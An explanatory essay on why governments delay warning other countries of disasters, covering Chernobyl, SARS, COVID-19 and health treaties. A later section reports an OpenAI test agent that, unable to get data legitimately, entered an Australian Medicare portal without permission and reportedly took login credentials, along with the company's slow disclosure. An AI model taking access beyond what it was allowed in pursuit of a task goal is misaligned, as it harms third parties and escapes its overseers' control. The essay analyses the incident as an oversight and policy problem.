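The governments that argued over Fortis and Credit Suisse all knew that a bank was failing. In an epidemic or a reactor accident, one government may know of the danger for days or weeks before the others, which can do little to protect themselves until they find out. A notification duty requires a government to tell others promptly about a dangerous event. Sending a warning takes almost no money or effort, but governments have often delayed because of how other countries react.

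### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a government discovers an outbreak of a new disease. If it reports the outbreak, other countries restrict trade and travel, and it loses 10 units. If it keeps quiet and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If somebody does find out, it loses 10 from the same restrictions and another 20 from blame for the concealment, or 30 in total. With a 25% chance of discovery, the expected loss from silence is 7.5, so the government does better to keep quiet. At 50%, the expected loss rises to 15 and it does better to report. The two choices are equal when the chance of discovery is one in three.

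| What changes | Cost of reporting | Cost of exposure | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Other countries double their restrictions | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Countries that report receive aid worth 5 | 5 | 30 | 17% |
| The blame for concealment rises by half | 10 | 40 | 25% |

This calculation leaves out the harm that a late warning does to other countries, so appeals to a government's sense of duty change its decision only if they add to the blame. Even if they raised the blame by half, a government with a 25% chance of discovery would only become indifferent between warning and staying silent. Doubling the chance of discovery would make silence clearly worse than warning.

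Early detection by outsiders matters most, because many outbreaks die out by themselves. If four in five do, and the rest grow until nobody can hide them, a government that has just found a few cases faces only a 20% chance of exposure, so it will wait. It will change its mind only if outsiders can spot small outbreaks too. Some governments also wait in good faith, because reporting a false alarm would subject them to the restrictions for nothing.

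### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next day but did not tell other governments. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff first looked for a leak in their own plant. Measurements elsewhere in Sweden and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union, but officials in Moscow told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, Soviet television read a brief statement admitting that a reactor was damaged.

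Ignorance explains only part of the Soviet delay in warning other countries about Chernobyl. The plant's managers at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact, but by the first night a government commission knew enough to order an evacuation. Soviet leaders seem to have badly underestimated the chance of discovery, which is very high for a large release of radioactive material. Their silence also delayed protection abroad. Poland began giving children iodine to protect their thyroid glands on 29 April, three days after the explosion, but iodine works best if people take it before the fallout arrives or soon afterwards.

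Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, and it took effect a month later. It covers accidents at reactors and other nuclear facilities when radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The country where the accident happens must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then promptly supply information others need to limit the harm, such as the likely cause, the weather and the results of radiation monitoring. Countries may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A companion treaty, adopted the same day, lets a country ask others for emergency help, which gives it a reason to report an accident.

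The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and the country where the accident happened first judges whether the release matters to other countries. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French investigators traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to harm people, so Russia might have had no duty to notify anyone even if the plant was the source.

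### SARS and the new health rules

The older rules on disease required governments to report outbreaks of only three diseases, cholera, yellow fever and plague, and did not cover new ones. Governments had to notify the WHO within 24 hours, but according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, a 2000 article in the WHO's *Bulletin*, they did not always comply, often because they feared that other countries would overreact.

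When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a deadly pneumonia, appeared in southern China in late 2002, the World Health Organization (WHO) could not alert its members without the consent of the country concerned. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) describes how the WHO learned of the outbreak. On 27 November, a Canadian system that scans news reports for signs of disease alerted the WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in the region. The WHO asked the Chinese government about it, but the government dismissed the request. The WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after Hong Kong newspapers reported an epidemic of unusual pneumonia. China then confirmed the outbreak but said it was under control. The WHO did not issue a global alert until 12 March, when hospital staff in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi were already falling ill.

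China's fear of the economic consequences was reasonable. Its hotels lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, though many travellers would have stayed away even without official restrictions. Exposure also brought blame, and in April 2003 China's leaders removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing.

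SARS gave governments a reason to finish a revision of the International Health Regulations that had dragged on since 1995. They adopted the new version in 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. Its main provisions on warnings are:

- A government must assess an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event might be an international emergency, whatever the disease, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment.
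- A government that finds evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller, must report that within 24 hours too.
- The WHO may use other sources, including news reports, and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government has 24 hours to give at least a first reply.
- If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share the information with other countries anyway.
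- The WHO's director-general may declare an international emergency and recommend how countries should respond.

The notification deadline is weak because a government can delay the start of the 24 hours by assessing an event slowly. The right to use other sources is more important because, in the example, it raises the chance of discovery without relying on the goodwill of a government with something to hide.

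### Whether governments now report sooner

Ge tested the effect of this change using the outbreak reports that the WHO publishes on its website, for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge argues that countries with close political ties to the rich Western powers have less reason to hide an outbreak, because they can expect help and mild restrictions when they report one. Isolated countries can expect little help and harsh restrictions, so the threat of exposure by the WHO should affect them most. Ge measured isolation by how far a country's votes in the UN General Assembly differed from those of the United States.

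After 2005, reports from isolated countries rose relative to those from other countries. Countries isolated from China or Russia showed no such rise, which is consistent with governments fearing Western restrictions most. The increase remained when Ge left out reports that showed no sign of official cooperation, which suggests that it was not due only to the WHO's new freedom to publish information that governments had not confirmed. The size of the increase is much less certain, since estimates differ more than fourfold depending on how the analysis accounts for trends within each country.

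Rewards and penalties also seem to affect reporting. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani studied meningitis in 54 African countries. After an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, more than many pilgrims could afford, so a government that reported meningitis risked drawing attention to its own pilgrims. In 1996 the WHO helped set up a scheme that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

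Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about five percentage points a year. Once countries could receive vaccine by reporting cases, the share rose by about six points a year. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no similar change. The drop was steeper outside the "meningitis belt", the region where epidemics are common. This fits the example, because governments outside the belt had a better chance of escaping notice than those inside it, which could not plausibly claim to have no cases. The vaccine scheme also introduced a standard method of reporting, which may explain some of the later rise. But better methods should have increased reporting most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it.

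Many delays occur because governments are unable to identify outbreaks quickly, not because they conceal them. Beltrami, an essayist for the legal society Middle Temple, cites an average of 19 days before the public learned of the 2009 influenza outbreaks, and more than three months for Ebola in West Africa. The Ebola outbreak began in a remote part of Guinea where doctors had never seen the disease, and a laboratory identified it only in March 2014. Field epidemiologists interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* complained of too few staff, poor access to laboratory tests, and political and bureaucratic obstacles. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop analysed how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that both inability and unwillingness caused delays. More laboratories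 would therefore help, but governments that fear the results have little reason to use them.

### COVID-19 under the new rules

The Regulations probably worked better for COVID-19 than the old ones had for SARS, at least at first. In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan raised the alarm about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. The WHO learned of the cluster on 31 December from a notice on the website of the city's health commission and from a network that circulates disease reports. It asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received an answer on 3 January, later than the rules allow. For SARS, the wait between the first alert and China's confirmation had been almost eleven weeks.

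Outsiders next needed to know whether patients were infecting one another. News reports could reveal a cluster of cases, but only people with access to the patients could investigate how it was growing. The Regulations require a government to keep supplying detailed information after its first notification, and China fell well short of this. Officials in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues, and the central government did not confirm transmission between people until 20 January.

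Concealment caused only part of the delay. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues point out in *Responding to Pandemic Risk* that evidence of human transmission was growing by mid-January, but many health authorities waited for proof. The American and European disease-control agencies were among them. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. A faster and more complete Chinese warning would have helped most if other governments had been willing to act on it. Some Asian governments, including South Korea's and Singapore's, needed less persuading.

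### Why leaders close borders against advice

A government is more likely to hide an outbreak if it expects other countries to punish it for reporting one. The 2005 International Health Regulations were supposed to reduce this fear by letting the WHO advise which restrictions were worthwhile. Governments may go beyond that advice, but they have to inform the WHO of disruptive measures within 48 hours, justify them scientifically and review them at least every three months. Governments face almost no consequences for ignoring these duties, and the WHO, which depends on them for money, has avoided naming governments that break the rules.

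In the 2009 influenza pandemic, 47 of the WHO's 193 members restricted trade or travel against its advice. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that the restrictions helped protect leaders from blame. Democracies with weak health systems were the most likely to impose them, and did so quickly. Their leaders depended on public approval and could expect to lose it if the disease overwhelmed their hospitals. Mexico, where the outbreak started, lost $2.3 billion in trade that spring.

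In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, more than 40 countries restricted travel from the affected region. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) reports that only two had done so before the WHO declared an emergency, and that the largest number acted in the two weeks after the declaration. This pattern remained after Worsnop accounted for the epidemic's severity and media coverage. An emergency declaration therefore seems to prompt the kind of restrictions that make countries reluctant to raise the alarm. That reluctance could lead to avoidable deaths, since later reviews cited in *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* concluded that better preparation and a faster, better-coordinated response might have prevented most of the epidemic's 11,000 deaths.

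A border closure suits a leader who wants to avoid blame. The public can see it at once, and it presents the disease as something foreigners bring. Most of the people it inconveniences cannot vote in the country that imposes it. If the disease arrives anyway, the leader can claim to have tried, whereas opponents can attack a leader who kept the border open. In a survey of 12,000 people in twelve countries in mid-March 2020, majorities wanted to close their borders completely until the virus was contained.

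By the end of March 2020 every country had restricted travel. For Worsnop, in *International Border Restrictions During COVID-19 as Global Health Security Theatre*, the revealing question is who moved first. Security theatre means measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. Worsnop recorded the date of the first significant restriction in all 196 countries bound by the Regulations, and found that 125 had acted by 29 February, when the WHO still advised against it. Experts had rated each government before the pandemic on how far it justified its rule by appealing to nationalism. Worsnop compared governments a quarter of the way from the top of this scale with those a quarter of the way from the bottom:

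- The more nationalist governments were 18.5 percentage points more likely to restrict travel by the end of February.
- On any given day they were 2.3 times as likely to impose their first restriction.
- After closing the border, they were about 40% less likely on any given day to order people to stay at home.

The last result is the best evidence that the border measures were for show, because a government that sincerely feared the virus would want to use the time gained to prepare at home. The first two results may instead reflect a nationalist leader's honest belief that foreigners are the main danger. Nearness to Wuhan affected how fast governments acted about as much as nationalism did, which suggests that many were responding to a real risk. Several governments told the WHO that their health systems were too weak to handle an outbreak.

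In a 2020 study, the political scientists Michael Kenwick and Beth Simmons compared how much countries had already invested in border control with how strict their pandemic measures were from January to mid-June. They measured investment by counting walls, inspection posts and border police. Countries that had invested more imposed tighter travel restrictions, after adjusting for wealth, population and democracy, but did not impose tighter measures at home, such as closing schools and workplaces. Kenwick and Simmons conclude that leaders facing an unfamiliar danger used the tools they already had.

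Worsnop tested the same idea on the timing of the first restrictions and did not find that earlier investment made countries act sooner. This is compatible with the other result, which concerns how strict the rules were over several months. Together, the results suggest that ideology influenced the decision to introduce restrictions, while existing walls and guards made it easier to tighten them.

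### What border closures achieve

Border restrictions may have been useful despite their political motive. Earlier studies of SARS and influenza had found that such restrictions could delay a disease but not keep it out. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the ban on travel from Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only three to five days, but cut cases exported to other countries by almost 80% until mid-February. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020, put returning residents in quarantine and imposed a strict lockdown. It recorded only about 25 COVID-19 deaths that year. Nobody can separate the effects of the border closure and the lockdown, but the country could hardly have eliminated the virus with open borders.

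On 29 February 2020 the WHO accepted that temporary restrictions might help countries with few international connections or little capacity to respond. Most restrictions were much less effective than New Zealand's, because they came too late, covered only some travellers or replaced measures at home. The case for an early, complete closure is strongest for an island that will use the delay to prepare. Even then, the closure discourages future warnings, because the next government to find a new disease will remember that the last one faced travel restrictions after reporting it.

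### The price of candour

South Africa's scientists had an unusually good network for sequencing the virus that causes COVID-19, and on 24 November 2021 the country told the WHO about a new variant with many mutations, soon named Omicron. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The European Union and the United States followed within days. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for detecting new variants quickly.

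Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 November, before South Africa's announcement. The variant had already spread beyond southern Africa, but most of the bans targeted that region. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December because Omicron was spreading widely at home, and the United States did so at the end of the month. Governments could not have known at first how fast the variant would spread, and a few days' delay was of some use to countries that were giving booster doses. But the bans stayed in place well after they had any realistic chance of keeping the variant out.

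South Africa would probably have gained little by keeping quiet. Laboratories elsewhere were already finding the variant, so the chance of discovery was close to 100%, and by the earlier calculation, reporting was much the better choice. The greater danger is that other governments will decide to look less carefully for new variants. A country that sequences few samples has nothing to report, so nobody can accuse it of concealment. There is no good evidence yet that governments are cutting back on sequencing for this reason, but such cuts would be hard to distinguish from cuts made for lack of money.

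One remedy would be to compensate countries for the losses that a warning brings. If restrictions cost 10 and compensation covered 8, a government would report whenever the chance of discovery was above about 7%. Other countries could also promise to keep restrictions short, but that promise is hardest to keep at the start of an outbreak, when voters are most frightened.

### What governments have agreed since COVID-19

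Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025. They create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". Von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Deal?* that it has no legal effects beyond those of the existing emergency. Negotiators dropped proposals to make the WHO's recommendations binding, so governments can still close their borders against its advice. The amendments also set up a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

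The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, goes further in rewarding cooperation. It would legally bind the countries that ratify it, once 60 have done so. They would have to strengthen prevention and surveillance, and help spread the production of medicines and vaccines. The treaty states that it gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or travel bans. In the committee vote before its adoption, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and eleven abstained, including Russia, Italy and Poland. The United States had left the negotiations in January 2025.

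Under the central bargain, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would share it and its genetic sequence with a network of laboratories so that companies could develop vaccines and tests quickly. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations and the rest at affordable prices. This addresses a grievance that Indonesia had raised earlier, when it demanded access to vaccines in exchange for samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus. Foreign companies could otherwise have used the samples to develop products that Indonesians could not afford.

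The WHO would distribute the pandemic supplies according to risk and need, so a country that shared nothing might benefit as much as one that warned everybody. This is a weaker incentive to report than the meningitis scheme, which gave vaccine to countries that demonstrated an epidemic. Poor countries would gain from the system as a whole, but the government deciding whether to report would still face the travel bans alone. Distribution by need is easier to defend on medical grounds, though, because people in a secretive country need vaccines as much as anyone else.

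Governments left the details to an annex, which they had hoped to finish by the World Health Assembly of May 2026. On 1 May, WHO (2026) announced that governments needed more time. The Assembly extended the talks until its May 2027 meeting, or an earlier special session, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. In September 2026 the negotiators still disagreed about what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases could take part, and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the talks as slow but calm.

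The latest round of negotiations ended on 13 November. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access to pathogens and on sharing benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that the negotiators again promised to finish by May 2027. The Agreement will not open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, so as of December 2026 no country is bound by it.

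## When an AI system causes harm in another country

Governments have a duty to warn other countries about nuclear accidents and epidemics. But when an AI system does harm abroad, the company that runs it will often know first, and may know long before any government does. This happened to Australia in 2026. In June, an AI agent (a program that works through a task by itself over many steps) entered a government health website without permission. The agent belonged to the American company OpenAI. The Australian government found out from an email in September.

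### From June to September

OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards it builds into its public products. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the agent had to work out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. It first tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, which is why accounts give different dates.

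Nobody noticed the Medicare breach at the time. In July OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, another American technology company, and OpenAI began searching its records of past tests for similar cases. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.

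Staff at the agency checked that inbox once a day and found the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September. They began testing for the reported weakness after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber intelligence, the same day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the government's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. On 24 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who was in New York for the UN General Assembly, complained by telephone to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then told reporters.

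Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of this from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The date for the signals directorate comes from the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

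| Period | Days | Who knew about the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 11 September | 1 | OpenAI, with its email unread in Australia |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 | Services Australia, which was checking the report |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | Services Australia and the signals directorate |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office and the central cyber and AI bodies too |

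OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 97 days between the breach and the announcement. (Some reports count 84 because they use the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.) The first 54 days would have been hard to shorten without watching the agents while they worked. OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model misuses the internet.

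The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI only had to write sooner. Meanwhile, the agency that could repair the weakness in a government website didn't know about it, although a foreign company did, and anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings.

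Some of the 14-day delay in Australia was reasonable, since an agency has to check that an email from a stranger is genuine. But OpenAI's email offered a briefing, and Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first contacted the company for details twelve days later, on 22 September.

### What the two sides agree on

The government and OpenAI both say that the agent had no permission to enter the portal, that nobody had asked it to break in, and that it took no personal records. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said that the government had since made it public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and for its response to it.

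The Australian government and OpenAI describe the incident differently. The prime minister's office said "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated" government websites, while OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Albanese assumed that OpenAI wanted the figures for commercial reasons, but the company says the breach happened during an evaluation. The government also said it would examine whether OpenAI had committed a crime. That could be hard to establish, because hacking offences usually require someone to have intended the access.

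The accounts of what the agent took also conflict. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. Stanciuc, reporting on the apology less than three weeks later, writes that the agent stole login credentials. If OpenAI learned this in between, its concern about reporting too early had some merit, but sending an early warning and correcting it later would still have been better.

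The Medicare portal was only one of four Australian sites involved. OpenAI notified the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day Albanese went public. The files that the agents downloaded from the institute seem to have been public already.

### Who had a duty to warn Australia

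Australia seems to have had no law that clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, led by the prime minister's department, recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which suggests that such reporting was not already mandatory.

American law does not appear to have required anyone to warn Australia. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, normally within 15 days. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the exposure of some spending statistics probably did not qualify. Even if it had, the law would not have required state officials to tell Australia. No federal law appears to have required OpenAI to report the breach or any US agency to pass on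 a warning. Australia learned about the breach from OpenAI rather than from the US government.

International law offers little more. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state should warn others of an emergency without delay, but the articles are not a binding treaty. They also cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, which would include a flood of contaminated water but not copied files.

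Australia was thus in a weaker position than the host authority of a foreign bank, which can at least ask the bank's home authority what it knows. No home authority for AI agents was required to know about the breach or to answer Australia's questions.

Services Australia knew how to handle a report of a weakness in its software. The review found that the government's procedures for malicious cyber-attacks were well designed and tested, but not designed for a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The email may have contributed to this, since it described the breach as a "security vulnerability" and arrived among tips from the public. If the sender had stated in the heading that its AI system had entered the agency's website, the message would probably have reached a minister faster.

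### How each side assigned responsibility

Australian ministers directed most of their criticism at OpenAI. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September, and called the breach "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards".

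The Australian government could have avoided blame by focusing only on the foreign company, but Albanese said an inquiry would also examine why Australia's own security agencies had failed to detect the breach. The government then ordered departments to check the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

Other details fit the theory of blame avoidance better. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. They may have wanted to control the story, or to be sure of the facts first. Gallagher said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. That is a sincere reason for waiting two more days, but it does not explain why the briefing was so late.

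The rapid review had a related weakness, because Services Australia and the signals directorate took part in it and so helped to judge their own conduct. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November but held back the findings. The findings nevertheless criticise both sides, describing the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure as "inadequate" and calling for Australian agencies to share information better.

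OpenAI mostly accepted blame. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October with an apology and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, notes that Altman had declined to appear, which reduced the coverage. Apologising was sensible if Miller and Reeves's results for American governors also hold for companies. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to apologise, because it hopes to expand in Australia.

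OpenAI's written apology also calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident which represents an emerging global challenge". The description is fair, and PM&C mentions comparable incidents outside Australia that OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, later revealed. But it also makes the failure sound less like OpenAI's own. The month's delay in sending an email was an ordinary mistake, even if the agent's behaviour was new.

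### What Australia plans to do

The incident did little direct damage, and its political effect has been much larger. On 10 November Albanese promised a regulator for AI safety with the power to impose large fines, as part of an AI law that the government intends to introduce in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, lists what developers would have to do:

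- build security into every stage of making a model, and manage serious risks;
- alert the government quickly when something goes wrong;
- let outside experts test their systems, a job that Marles said would fall to the AI Safety Institute;
- publish their safety plans.

The review was more cautious than the prime minister about compulsory reporting, asking the government only to consider it. It also suggested exploring a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to stop this. Under a similar offence for AI, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the agent to break in.

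In October, a bipartisan parliamentary committee advised the Australian government to go further and place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to show new models to Australia's security agencies early, as a condition of training the models in Australia.

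That condition works only on companies that want to train models there. The review therefore recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and training in Australia, in order to "maximise leverage" over them. But a government that has attracted a company's investment also has something to lose by punishing it. American state examiners were similarly gentler with local banks when unemployment was high.

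Australia could threaten to exclude an AI company from its market, as host countries can with a badly supervised bank. But exclusion would not have kept this agent out, because OpenAI had not released the model anywhere and the agent reached the portal over the internet. Exclusion would punish a company after a breach but would not protect websites from further breaches.

### When the home government hears first

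Disclosure went very differently when the danger was to the cryptography that protects internet communications. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

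Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. Britain learned the details from the United States. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use.

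There were good reasons to tell few people about the algorithm flaw. A flaw in a widely used algorithm exposes users in every country, and each additional government that knows the details could leak or exploit them. Telling Services Australia early about the Medicare breach carried almost no risk, because only that agency could repair the weakness involved. A rule requiring companies to tell all governments everything at once would have improved the handling of the Medicare breach but made the algorithm flaw more dangerous.

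But limiting who knows the details leaves other countries dependent on the United States. The companies decide what to tell the US government, and it decides which allies to brief. A country that isn't briefed can follow the public advice and replace its old cryptography, but it can't check how urgent this is or which systems to replace first. The US government may also have mixed motives, because its intelligence agencies could use such a flaw to read other countries' messages. Other governments can't check whether the agencies delayed a warning for this reason, though there is no evidence that they did, and the public advice to move faster makes such a flaw less useful to them.

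The two cases also differ in how much the home country had at stake. The cryptographic weaknesses threatened American networks as well as foreign ones, so protecting Americans required action that helped everybody. The home share of the benefit, *s* in the first section's decision rule, was therefore large. For the Medicare portal it was close to zero, so a faithful American official would have had almost no national reason to warn Australia.

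### Testing the remedies on the Medicare case

A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to write. If the company had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier. But if the deadline started only after an assessment, as it does in the International Health Regulations, OpenAI could have investigated for a month and still met it. The deadline should therefore run from when a company has good reason to suspect a breach, and the rule should let the company correct its first report without a penalty.

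OpenAI has said it would support compulsory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". An untested promise is weaker than a rule, but a company that has made one publicly will find a long delay harder to explain.

Making developers pay for the harm their systems do abroad would give them a reason to control their agents better. That incentive would have been weak in this case because the damage was so small. Australia could have claimed the cost of investigating the breach and moving the data, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. It would also have needed OpenAI's own records to prove what happened. Collecting the money would be fairly easy if the company had customers and plans in Australia, but much harder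 if it had neither.

Liability can also discourage reporting. Suppose a company loses 10 if it reports a breach and 30 if it stays silent and is found out, the same figures as in the previous section's outbreak example. Silence then costs less on average when the chance of discovery is below one in three. If the company must also pay damages of 20 whenever a breach becomes known, it loses 30 by reporting and 50 if found out, so silence costs less on average when the chance of discovery is below 60%. If the 20 is instead a fine for failing to report, the company still loses only 10 by reporting but 50 if found out, and the threshold falls to 20%.

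Australian agencies had not detected the Medicare breach in almost three months, so the chance of discovery without OpenAI's help was probably low, but OpenAI still reported it. It may have feared a leak or thought it owed Australia a warning, but other governments cannot rely on every company to act on such motives. A law could reduce damages for companies that report promptly and add a fine for those that do not, which would keep the incentive to prevent harm without rewarding silence.

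None of this would have shortened the 14 days that the news spent inside the Australian government. To shorten that delay, companies and governments need to agree beforehand on whom to contact and what happens next. Staff on duty at all hours at a national contact point could have read OpenAI's email on 10 September, called the company that day and alerted the AI Safety Institute. They could also have warned the other agencies on the list, two of which waited more than a week longer to hear from OpenAI. This is the cheapest remedy, and Australia can adopt most of it alone. But a contact point, which Services Australia's inbox already was, is useful only if developers know about it and somebody has the authority to act on what they report.

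The hardest delay to shorten from abroad is the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. The committee's independent experts might have helped if they could have seen how agents behaved during tests, but if they saw only finished safety reports, they would have learned of the breach no sooner than OpenAI did. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and may find older cases that its staff missed.

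Placing such experts in a laboratory in California would require the company's consent or an American law. Australia could offer permission to train models on its territory in return for access. Countries with smaller markets and nothing else the companies need would have to rely on the US government to get access for them, or on the companies to tell them when something had gone wrong.

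## What governments have agreed about AI risk, and what holds them back

No treaty requires the United States or China, where most of the strongest AI developers are based, to warn other countries about a dangerous AI system or to limit how capable such systems may become. Governments have agreed on many other things since 2023, but very little of what they agreed is binding, and the binding parts mostly concern other problems.

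### What exists in December 2026

A series of international summits on AI began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. There the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models could do serious or even catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits beyond which they would not develop or release a model unless they could control its risks. China did not sign the governments' statement in Seoul, and the United States and Britain did not sign the one in Paris in February 2025. The United States and China both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. Like the earlier agreements, it was voluntary.

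| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | A different group each time | Nothing enforceable |
| Network of national AI safety and security institutes, 2024 | At its launch, nine countries and the EU, without China | Nothing; members compare methods and test models together |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Countries that ratify it | Respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI |
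| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, 2025 | All UN members | Nothing; 40 experts summarise the evidence each year and governments discuss it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Nothing enforceable; companies promise safety measures |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Talks and a means of contact, with no published duty to report anything |

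The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, wrote the only treaty in the table. The treaty's rules apply mainly to public bodies. Each country may choose how to deal with private companies, and national defence is not covered. The United States signed the treaty in 2024, but countries do not have to apply it until they ratify it. It sets no limit on AI systems' capabilities and no deadline for warning other countries.

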